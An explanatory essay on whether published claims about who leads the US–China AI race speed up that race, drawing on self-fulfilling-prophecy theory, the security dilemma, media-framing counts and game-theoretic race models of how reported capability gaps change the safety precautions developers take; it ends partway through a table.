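# How published assessments of who is winning the AI race affect the behaviour of companies and governments

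## What a race assessment is and how it could make itself true

Companies and governments compete to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), and analysts, agencies and websites regularly publish claims about who is ahead. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, a May 2026 essay for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe one gap between the United States and China. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek showed four months later that it had mastered the same approach. After reading that figure, an American official might decide that there is no time for safety testing, while a Chinese executive might decide that such a small lead is no cause for panic. The question is whether publishing such figures changes what the competitors do, and whether it speeds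 up the race.

A race assessment is any published claim about who is ahead in a competition, how far ahead they are, or who will win. The competitor in front is the leader and the one behind is the laggard. A lead estimate is a race assessment that gives the size of the gap, for example in months or percentage points. A capability leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by test scores or user votes. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest with a finish line, a winner and losers. It doesn't require a number, as in the title of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". Writers can also estimate a lead without race framing, as Arbel and Tokson do when they put the gap at four months in an essay where they reject the idea of a race.

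Estimates of an AI lead are less certain than they look. In the naval race before the First World War, an analyst could count battleships. James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that AI has no such agreed measure, so a clever choice of statistics can support any story. By his figures, the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers as China and invests almost three times as much, yet some studies put China ahead on investment in AI start-ups.

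### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert Merton named the central idea the self-fulfilling prophecy, which he defined as a false picture of a situation that leads people to behave in a new way that makes the picture true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates this with a parable about a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. Seeing the queue, more people join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so within two days the rumour is true. Merton added that the prophet will afterwards cite these events as proof of having been right.

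Merton's main subject was racial discrimination in the United States, but he also briefly described two nations that come to believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

A self-fulfilling assessment is a race assessment that becomes true, or closer to true, because people believed it and acted on it. A self-defeating assessment becomes less true because people acted on it, as when a report of a close race leads the laggard to give up, or a report of a comfortable lead leads the leader to relax. Merton mentioned this opposite case in a footnote and called it the "suicidal prophecy". An assessment can be self-defeating in one respect and self-fulfilling in another. If a report puts the United States behind a rival, and Congress responds with funding that moves the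 country ahead, the ranking is no longer true, but the idea that the two countries are racing is truer than before.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011), the sociologist Michael Biggs tests whether a belief caused an outcome or only anticipated it by asking whether a different belief would have led to a different result. A teacher's high opinion of a pupil is self-fulfilling if a low opinion would have produced a worse pupil, but not if the opinion only tracks real talent and changing it would make no difference. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake their belief for a reflection of facts that it helped to create. He applies the test to Merton's own example and asks whether white Americans denied Black children good schools because they believed them less intelligent, or believed it because it excused what they wanted to do anyway. Much of the talk about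 an AI race raises the same doubt about whether the belief drives the behaviour or excuses it.

Biggs also explains why sensible people act on unreliable information. Withdrawing money from a sound bank wastes an hour, but leaving it in a failing bank loses the whole deposit. If acting loses c and ignoring a true warning loses L, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability that the warning is true exceeds c/L. With an hour worth one dollar and a deposit of 100 dollars, any chance of collapse above one percent justifies joining the queue. A government that regards losing an AI race as ruinous is in much the same position, because L is so large that even a poor estimate of who is ahead can lead it to act.

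The historical record is less dramatic than Merton's parable. Runs forced sound American banks to suspend withdrawals in the panic of 1893, but Biggs finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. In the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for the parable, the banks that failed already differed financially from those that survived. Biggs also reports an experiment in which false rankings changed people's behaviour but quality still mattered. Salganik and Watts inverted a music website's popularity ranking, so that users took the least downloaded songs for the most popular. Downloads of the "worst" songs rose and those of the "best" fell, but over time the very best songs climbed back.

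### Rivals who only want to be safe

Unlike Merton's depositors, states often have quarrels with one another, or fear that they might. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the security dilemma as the fact that many of the means by which a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony.

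Jervis used two games to show when such states can hold back. In the Stag Hunt, hunters who stay at their posts share a stag, and anyone who runs off after a rabbit ruins the hunt for the rest. Every player's favourite outcome is that all co-operate. The second best is to chase a rabbit while the others stay put, the third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and the worst is to wait alone for the stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the top two outcomes are swapped, so each player most wants to exploit the other's restraint.

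How much a race assessment can matter depends on which game the competitors are playing. If outcomes are scored from 4 (best) down to 1 (worst) and p is the probability that the rival holds back, then in the Stag Hunt holding back yields 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, which is 1 + 3p, while racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is above one half, and a report that the rival is sprinting would switch a player from holding back to racing if it lowered p from 0.6 to 0.4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, holding back yields 1 + 2p and racing yields 2 + 2p, so racing is better at every value of p and the report doesn't change the player's choice. (The scores are only ranks, so the threshold of one half is illustrative.) Jervis notes that indefinite repetition makes the Prisoner's Dilemma behave more like the Stag Hunt. Much of the disagreement about AI race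 talk stems from disagreement about which of these games applies.

An assessment can also bias a decision by what it leaves out. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and concluded in favour of the railway without mentioning the possibility that neither would build.

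Jervis called the resulting escalation the spiral model in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later essay on his work, explains that states that seek only security can still fuel competition and sour their relations. Jervis contrasted this with a deterrence model, in which the danger comes from looking weak to an aggressor. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the policy that works in one situation often makes matters worse in the other. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes reserves the word "spiral" for conflicts driven by misperception, as distinct from those driven by real competition for security. Better information could calm a conflict driven by misperception, but it would do less for two governments that already understand each other well.

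Looking back on his career in *Psychology and Security*, Jervis wrote that the fundamental question about most foreign policy disputes is whether hostility reflects a real conflict of interests or is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy. He never settled that question for the Cold War, the case he knew best, and had given different answers over the years. By then he thought it quite possible that neither a harder nor a softer American line would have ended it peacefully any sooner.

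### Five links from a claim to a faster race

Five things must happen in turn for a race assessment to intensify a race: it is published, a company or government believes it, that company or government changes its behaviour as a result, a rival responds, and the race becomes more intense. Each step needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence that would show it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
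| Publication | A dated claim about who leads, which came out before the behaviour in question | A general mood of rivalry |
| Belief | Memos, minutes or testimony in which decision makers rely on the claim | A speech that repeats it, since speakers also cite claims merely because they are useful |
| Changed behaviour | A decision that departs from earlier plans, or from what similar actors did without the claim | A budget that was rising anyway |
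| A rival's response | Decisions on the other side that trace back to the first side's move | Growth on the other side that follows from its own plans |
| A more intense race | Both sides moving faster, spending more or testing less than the earlier trend would predict | Higher spending on one side |

Most writing on the subject stops at the third link. The US Defense Department's AI budget request, for example, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, a period full of warnings about China. Even if the warnings caused the whole increase, the figure covers only the US side. China might not have noticed, might have been following its own plan, or might have chosen to compete somewhere else. An AI budget can also pay for safety research or office software as easily as for a faster model, so its size is weak evidence of how hard anybody is racing.

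A further complication with the fourth link is that a rival may be reacting to the technology itself. Anyone who credits a race assessment with the reaction has to rule out this simpler explanation. For example, Arbel and Tokson argue that the release of o1 settled whether this kind of model could work at scale, and that competitors then redirected their efforts towards a confirmed target. If so, they were responding to a product, and could have done so without any published estimate of OpenAI's lead.

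### Four views of what race talk does

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was an early statement of the view that talk of a race helps to create one. The paper treats the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. A race rewards developers who cut corners on safety and governance, and it can make conflict more likely. The narrative can push people in that direction before any race exists, so Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. But they wrote that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and China announced its ambition to lead.

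Later writers have strengthened the claim. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. Arbel and Tokson write that the race metaphor in effect "manufactures" a security dilemma: each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, and each new round of spending then serves as proof that the competition is real, as with Merton's prophet. Direct evidence is scarce. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is thin evidence, but it concerns the rival's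 response, which most accounts leave out.

Many American officials would argue that the race is real and that staying silent about it would be reckless. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully share its makers' aims. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans subject to Chinese AI. The view is bipartisan. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. People who make these statements usually believe that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, will gain an advantage that nobody can ever reverse. If they are right, a government that learns too late that it is behind cannot catch up.

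Analysts outside Washington make versions of the same case. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is bleaker, describing two governments that both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. On this account, an alarming assessment is accurate, and the harm comes from ignoring it. Even critics accept part of this argument. The technology executive Alvin Graylin thinks American strategy rests on an incomplete picture, but he accepts in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the competition with China is real and the risks are genuine. The argument still needs evidence that the rival is pursuing the same goal and that coming second would be as damaging as its proponents say, which an estimate of who is ahead cannot provide on its own.

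A more cynical explanation is that people warn of a race to get money. Lewis regards declarations of an arms race as usually political rhetoric, which people use to press for spending or to criticise whoever is in office. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the news site Transformer, gives examples. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI to match it. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate about Chinese competitors while testifying about a privacy scandal. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir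 both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.

If this account is right, companies adopt the race framing because it serves their interests, and the assessment itself explains little. Without it, they would find another argument. There is good evidence of motive but weaker evidence of effect. Race talk also serves people who want opposite things. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has invoked China in favour of tighter limits on chip exports, while the chip maker Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Some of the people who talk about a race also plainly believe in it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that defence vendors and their investors may be motivated by profit, but finds in the early writings of Altman and of Anthropic's Dario Amodei a deep conviction that AI is a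 winner-take-all game. Transformer also acknowledges that there are true believers. It discloses that its own main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the think tanks that the article describes as shaping policy under President Biden.

This explanation is compatible with the idea that race talk creates the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-authored the research behind the Transformer article, holds both views. People can later come to sincerely believe a story that began as a sales pitch, and Biggs counts such cases as self-fulfilling as long as they are mistaken about what caused what.

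On a more hopeful view, accurate assessments calm a race by showing that the leader has a safe margin. Jervis argues that a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, and need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. When Americans argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents held that the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive even a Soviet lead, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. An estimate that both camps trusted might have narrowed their disagreement. Uncertainty may be a danger in its own right, and Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Bank history offers some support for the hopeful view. Biggs reports that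 solvent banks survived panics because large depositors had better information and stayed calm.

But a margin that reassures the leader may frighten everyone else. Jervis points out that a state which is safe because it is stronger than its neighbours can also exploit them, and that the neighbours will arm in response. An accurate report can also show that the lead is thin, and in formal models of AI races the risk that each competitor accepts depends on how it sees the gap. Merton had little faith in information as a cure for self-fulfilling prophecies. Bank suspensions in the United States averaged 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits, they averaged 28 a year. Insurance removed depositors' reason to run without making them better judges of banks.

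### Whether speed pays, and whether there is a finish line

All four views can accept that people are racing. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, thinks this concedes too much. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. If champions play chess furiously in a room where all the prizes are for checkers, they are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament and their strategy is a mistake. Likewise, many groups are building AI very fast, but speed may not be the best move for any of them, even a purely selfish one.

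Grace compares this to a set of cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or hostile soldiers. A city has no reason to want the biggest horse in its own square just because other cities are hauling theirs in. Grace cares about the distinction because people use "we must win the race" to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on co-ordination with rivals who supposedly cannot stop. Both justifications require that the incentives really are those of a race.

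In Jervis's Stag Hunt, a false alarm can create a real incentive to defect, because defecting is the right choice once others do it. In Grace's story, reports of a race could start every city hauling, but each would still be worse off for joining in. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a related conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the hawks' own premises. They argue that if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give a decisive military advantage, and if states put their survival first, then a race to build it raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the system. The disagreement with officials such as Hegseth is therefore about how dangerous the technology is, which can't be judged from estimates of who is ahead.

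Arbel and Tokson challenge a different assumption, that the race has a finish line. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but they argue that military AI is an open-ended accumulation of capabilities, and that a country could "win" for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival. Leads also shrink as knowledge spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies train models on the outputs of other companies' models, and spies steal unpublished work. A leader that speeds up may therefore help its rivals speed up too.

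Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines are exceptions, having lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. The more serious difficulty is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI and an early lead compounds. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent a lasting lead, and the finish-line thesis depends on that forecast. A separate Lowy Institute article questions only the decisive advantage, arguing that Chinese laboratories would probably follow an American superintelligence closely. Two rivals can spend heavily and skip their safety tests even with no finish line in sight.

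### Counting the race framing

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made a first attempt to measure how common race talk is, which matters if such talk drives behaviour. The researchers studied some 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019. They sorted each use of what they called the competition frame by whether its purpose was to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose.

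A larger study, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It counted a competition frame wherever a mention of AI was within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle" or "rivalry". This frame appeared 1,702 times, compared with 688 for mass unemployment, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. It was still rare. In 2020 it appeared in 1.3 percent of articles about AI, and over the whole period more than 95 percent of articles used none of the four frames. The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015.

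These figures describe the press before ChatGPT. The frame included contests between companies as well as between countries, and a search for neighbouring words picks up articles that mock the idea of an AI arms race along with those that promote it. The counts also don't measure influence, since a single briefing that a defence secretary reads may matter more than a thousand wire stories.

The count does not establish what caused what. Imbrie and colleagues raise only the possibility that hardening views among foreign policy specialists between 2012 and 2015 later encouraged a sense of competition among general audiences. Journalists may instead have written about rivalry because governments and companies were becoming rivals. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, used the frame more than any other outlet, 380 times. That fits the suspicion that companies were selling the idea of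 a race, but companies that sincerely believed in one would have put out the same releases.

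## A model in which the reported lead sets the risk taken

Under assumptions that anyone can inspect, a mathematical model can show what a rational company would do if it learned that its rival was two months behind instead of twelve. Counting newspaper articles can't show how a company would respond. Much later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Its most surprising result was that a race can become more dangerous as the competitors learn more about each other's progress. If so, even an accurate race assessment could do harm, provided that the competitors believe it.

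### Capability, safety and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, while another has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.3. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less capable team wins, and everybody faces a 70 percent chance of disaster.

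The value of μ, the upper limit of capability, determines how much a team can gain by dropping safety precautions. Dropping all of them adds one point to the team's score. That rarely changes the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it outweighs any difference in capability when they range from 0 to 0.5.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes an enmity of 0.4 as meaning that a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Since only the winner's precautions matter, the winner's expected payoff is its own s, and each loser's is (1 − e) times the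 winner's s.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its choice alone. All the teams may still be worse off than if they had agreed on different choices. They could reach this equilibrium gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others until further cuts bring no gain.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

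In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams face the same decision and choose the same safety level s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). With μ and e both at 1, two teams would each choose 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2.

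If each team learns its own capability, x, but nobody else's, the same balance of gain and cost gives s = x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams take more risk than strong teams, because a strong team will probably win anyway and would bear the extra risk itself.

In the third case, every team knows every other team's capability, and what matters is the gap Δ between the leader and the team in second place. If the leader chooses a safety level s, accepting defeat is worth (1 − e)s to the laggard. To overtake, the laggard must set its own safety slightly below s − Δ, so winning is worth roughly s − Δ to it. The laggard therefore gains by overtaking only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which means that s is greater than Δ/e. So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the laggard has no reason to overtake. With an enmity e of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 if it sees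 a gap of 0.4, and 0.05 if it sees a gap of 0.04.

None of the three safety levels can exceed 1. The percentages below apply the paper's risk formulas to a race between two teams.

| What the teams know | Safety level in equilibrium | Risk of disaster if μ = 2 and e = 1 | Risk of disaster if μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 33% | 78% |
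| Everybody's | Δ/e (for the leader) | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on how often each produces a reckless winner. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The probability of this falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader is reckless whenever the second team is close behind, and the probability of this falls only in proportion to 1/μ. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when differences in capability are large compared with what corner-cutting can achieve, but it can be safer when both those differences and enmity are small.

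This is an example of an information hazard, which *AI race*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines as a risk arising from the spread of true information. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams share more knowledge when capabilities and enmity are low and otherwise keep it secret, though they conceded that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. An accurate capability leaderboard makes such knowledge public, which moves competitors from the second row of the table towards the third.

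### When a small advantage doesn't settle the race

The result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score wins for certain. Under that rule a sliver of extra speed can turn defeat into victory, so a close race makes corner-cutting extremely tempting. In practice the slower laboratory sometimes gets lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the rest of the set-up for two competing states and replaced this rule with a probability. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

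exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Here m is decisiveness. When m is 0, each state is equally likely to win. A state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Some states discover that they are far apart, and the laggard stops taking risks because it can't catch up. Others discover that they are close and cut their precautions drastically. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' chart comparing the two scenarios, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer until decisiveness reaches about 6, and riskier above that. When decisiveness is very low, no state sacrifices any safety, whatever it knows.

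At those settings, openness also adds no risk when decisiveness is unlimited. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe that case, give a risk of 49.5 percent under both private and public knowledge. The chart is therefore weak evidence for a general rule against publishing who is ahead. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote that there is no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive. They pointed out that leading AI laboratories regularly published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to what the older model predicts. They also warned readers against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

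Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose inferring it from how certain the participants are about the route to success, and illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built, and American spending on the project rose to 0.4 percent of national income in 1944. By the same reasoning, the release of OpenAI's o1 may have raised decisiveness in AI. If Arbel and Tokson are right that it confirmed which approach worked, rivals learned from it how to turn effort into progress, as well as where OpenAI stood.

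The paper's other historical cases, among them the missile gap of the 1950s, are illustrations chosen to fit the model. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public, and the United States, a close second, hurried to put up its own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the prediction for closely matched competitors, but they also differed in many other ways.

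### A false report that both sides believe

Both papers consider only accurate information, but an estimate of the lead can be wrong. The calculation below appears in neither paper, though it uses only their formulas for very high decisiveness. In that limit, with a gap of Δ and enmity e, the leader's safety is Δ/e and the laggard's is (1 − e)Δ/e. Suppose enmity is 0.8, both sides believe a published figure for the gap, and each knows the other believes it. Both then choose their level of safety based on the reported gap, but the true gap still determines who wins.

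| True gap | Reported gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | Leader | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.025 | Leader | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.025 | Leader | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.075 | Laggard | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.175 | Laggard | 82.5% |

In the second row, an alarmist report gives the lead as 0.1 when it is actually 0.5. The leader cuts its safety from 0.625 to 0.125 and wins, as it would have done without the cut. The cut raises the risk of disaster from 37.5 to 87.5 percent.

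Overstating the gap is also harmful. In the fourth row, the true gap is only 0.1, but the reported gap is three times as large. The assessment is self-defeating, because the leader, thought to be well ahead, chooses a safety level of 0.375 and loses to a laggard whose level is 0.075. Since the less careful developer wins, the risk rises from 87.5 to 92.5 percent, even though both developers are more careful than they would have been if they had known the true gap.

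These rows follow from a simple rule. The leader's score minus the laggard's equals the true gap minus the reported gap (as long as the reported gap is below e), so the leader wins unless the report exaggerates its lead. Understating the lead can never reduce the risk, because the leader still wins and takes the same precautions or fewer. Exaggerating the lead reduces the risk only if the laggard, which then wins, chooses more safety than the leader would have chosen on true information. The laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the reported gap divided by e, and the leader's would have been the true gap divided by e, so (1 − e) times the reported gap must exceed the true gap.

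At an enmity of 0.8, the report must make the lead look more than five times its real size to reduce the risk, as in the last row. Even then the benefit is small. The laggard's safety can't exceed 1 − e, or 0.2, so no exaggeration can bring the risk below 80 percent, and none helps at all if the true gap is 0.16 or more. The benefit can be much larger between friendlier competitors. With an enmity of 0.2 and a true gap of 0.1, reporting a gap of 0.3 would cut the risk from 50 to 20 percent.

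The model partly supports the hopeful view that accurate assessments calm a race. An accurate report keeps a leader with a large margin from panicking needlessly. But when two bitter rivals are close, even an accurate report leads to a risk of 87.5 percent.

### Three beliefs that race talk can change

A race assessment affects behaviour by changing how far apart the competitors believe they are. As an example of how uncertainty about a rival can affect decisions, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Describing AI development as a race can change behaviour even without mentioning a gap, because two other quantities in the model also depend on what competitors believe.

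Beliefs about decisiveness also affect how much risk competitors take. People who think the next breakthrough will settle everything will accept more risk for a small advantage than people who expect a long and uncertain search. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may needlessly increase the risk. A forecast that AGI is two years away could make competitors less careful, even without any claim about who is ahead.

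The other is enmity, which in these models is high when the rivals are hostile, but also when losing would be very bad for the loser, as it would be if the technology brought military dominance. The slogan "winner takes all" combines the second and third beliefs, since it implies both that a narrow advantage is enough to win and that the loser gets nothing. In the formula Δ/e, doubling the perceived enmity has the same effect as halving the perceived gap. A leader with a gap of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, but 0.25 if a speech or a strategy paper persuades it that enmity is 0.8. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials in a real government might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if they come to regard lagging behind a rival as unacceptable.

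Competitors can also lower enmity deliberately. Bova and colleagues study a proposal called the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies promise to donate a large share of any enormous future profits to good causes. If the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and a company regards such donations as d times as bad as a disaster, its effective enmity is multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). For example, if the companies pledge half of the prize and d is 0.4, an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.5 raises its safety from 0.625 to 1. The promise has to be believable, and it might be hard to enforce against a company that had just built the most powerful technology in the world.

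### Laggards who gamble

In the Armstrong model, news of a tie is the most dangerous kind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also lets competitors wait, and its conclusion is less uniform. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, either can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better, and a state that deploys can choose a more powerful version or a safer one.

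If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits and doesn't use a risky version of the technology unless it catches up. If they are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology before knowing how to make it safe. In that case, catching up would make the laggard more careful, because it could achieve the same performance with less risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers playing a simple race game also behaved less safely when they were behind.

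The same headline, "the gap is closing", could therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how close the laggard already was. An assessment meant to reassure the leader may also lead a capable laggard to conclude that it has one chance left.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest versions of a technology, research that makes those versions somewhat safer can tempt them to deploy, so the total risk may fall by less than expected, or even rise. A report that a rival has made its systems safer could conceivably have the same effect.

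### A prize that may not be worth winning

In the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu, everyone knows that winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. No outcome is worse than 0, so an attempt to win never has a negative expected value, however reckless it is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a company if the market is below a critical size, but that in larger markets companies race even though the expected value is negative.

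Joining a dangerous race can be rational for a company, because staying out doesn't prevent a disaster that its rival will cause anyway. Suppose a rival is certain to build a system that has a fifty percent chance of ruining everyone. Joining the race at the same level of risk leaves the chance of ruin unchanged and gives the company some chance of winning if things go well. Each company can reason this way until all of them are pursuing something that none would have wanted to build alone. The fact that companies are racing is therefore poor evidence that they think the prize is worth having.

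In this model, splitting the same industry resources among more companies makes things worse, because the companies shift from safety towards speed. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical market size and lowers it on the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three factors that determine whether racing is worthwhile: how heavily developers discount the future, the share of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest itself. A claim about who is ahead most directly affects the contest. It doesn't make developers more patient or reduce the share of the hazard that falls on others.

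Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also allow a disaster to be worse than defeat, and ask when a state would choose to stop out of self-interest alone. Two states each decide whether to pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent chance of losing control. The cost of losing control, C, can exceed the benefit of a safe win, which is again 1. The model also includes the perceived gap, the winner's advantage W (which corresponds to enmity) and technological uncertainty σ (which acts as the inverse of decisiveness).

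The value of C above which a state pauses depends on whether its rival pauses or races. In the formulas below, q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice, s is the safety level when racing (0.85), and B is (1 − s)/σ. Against a rival that pauses, a state pauses if C is at least (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1. Against a rival that races, it pauses only if C is at least (sW/(1 − s)) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1, which is a much higher threshold. The table applies these formulas to the case that the paper calls "informed enemies" (W = 1 and σ = 0.1), with the cost of lost control set at twice the value of a safe win.

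| Perceived gap | Leader's two thresholds for C | Laggard's two thresholds for C | Result when C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if not |
| 0.1 | 0.4 and 4.3 | 2.8 and 13.4 | Both race |
| 0.2 | 0 and 1.4 | 3.6 and 16.4 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

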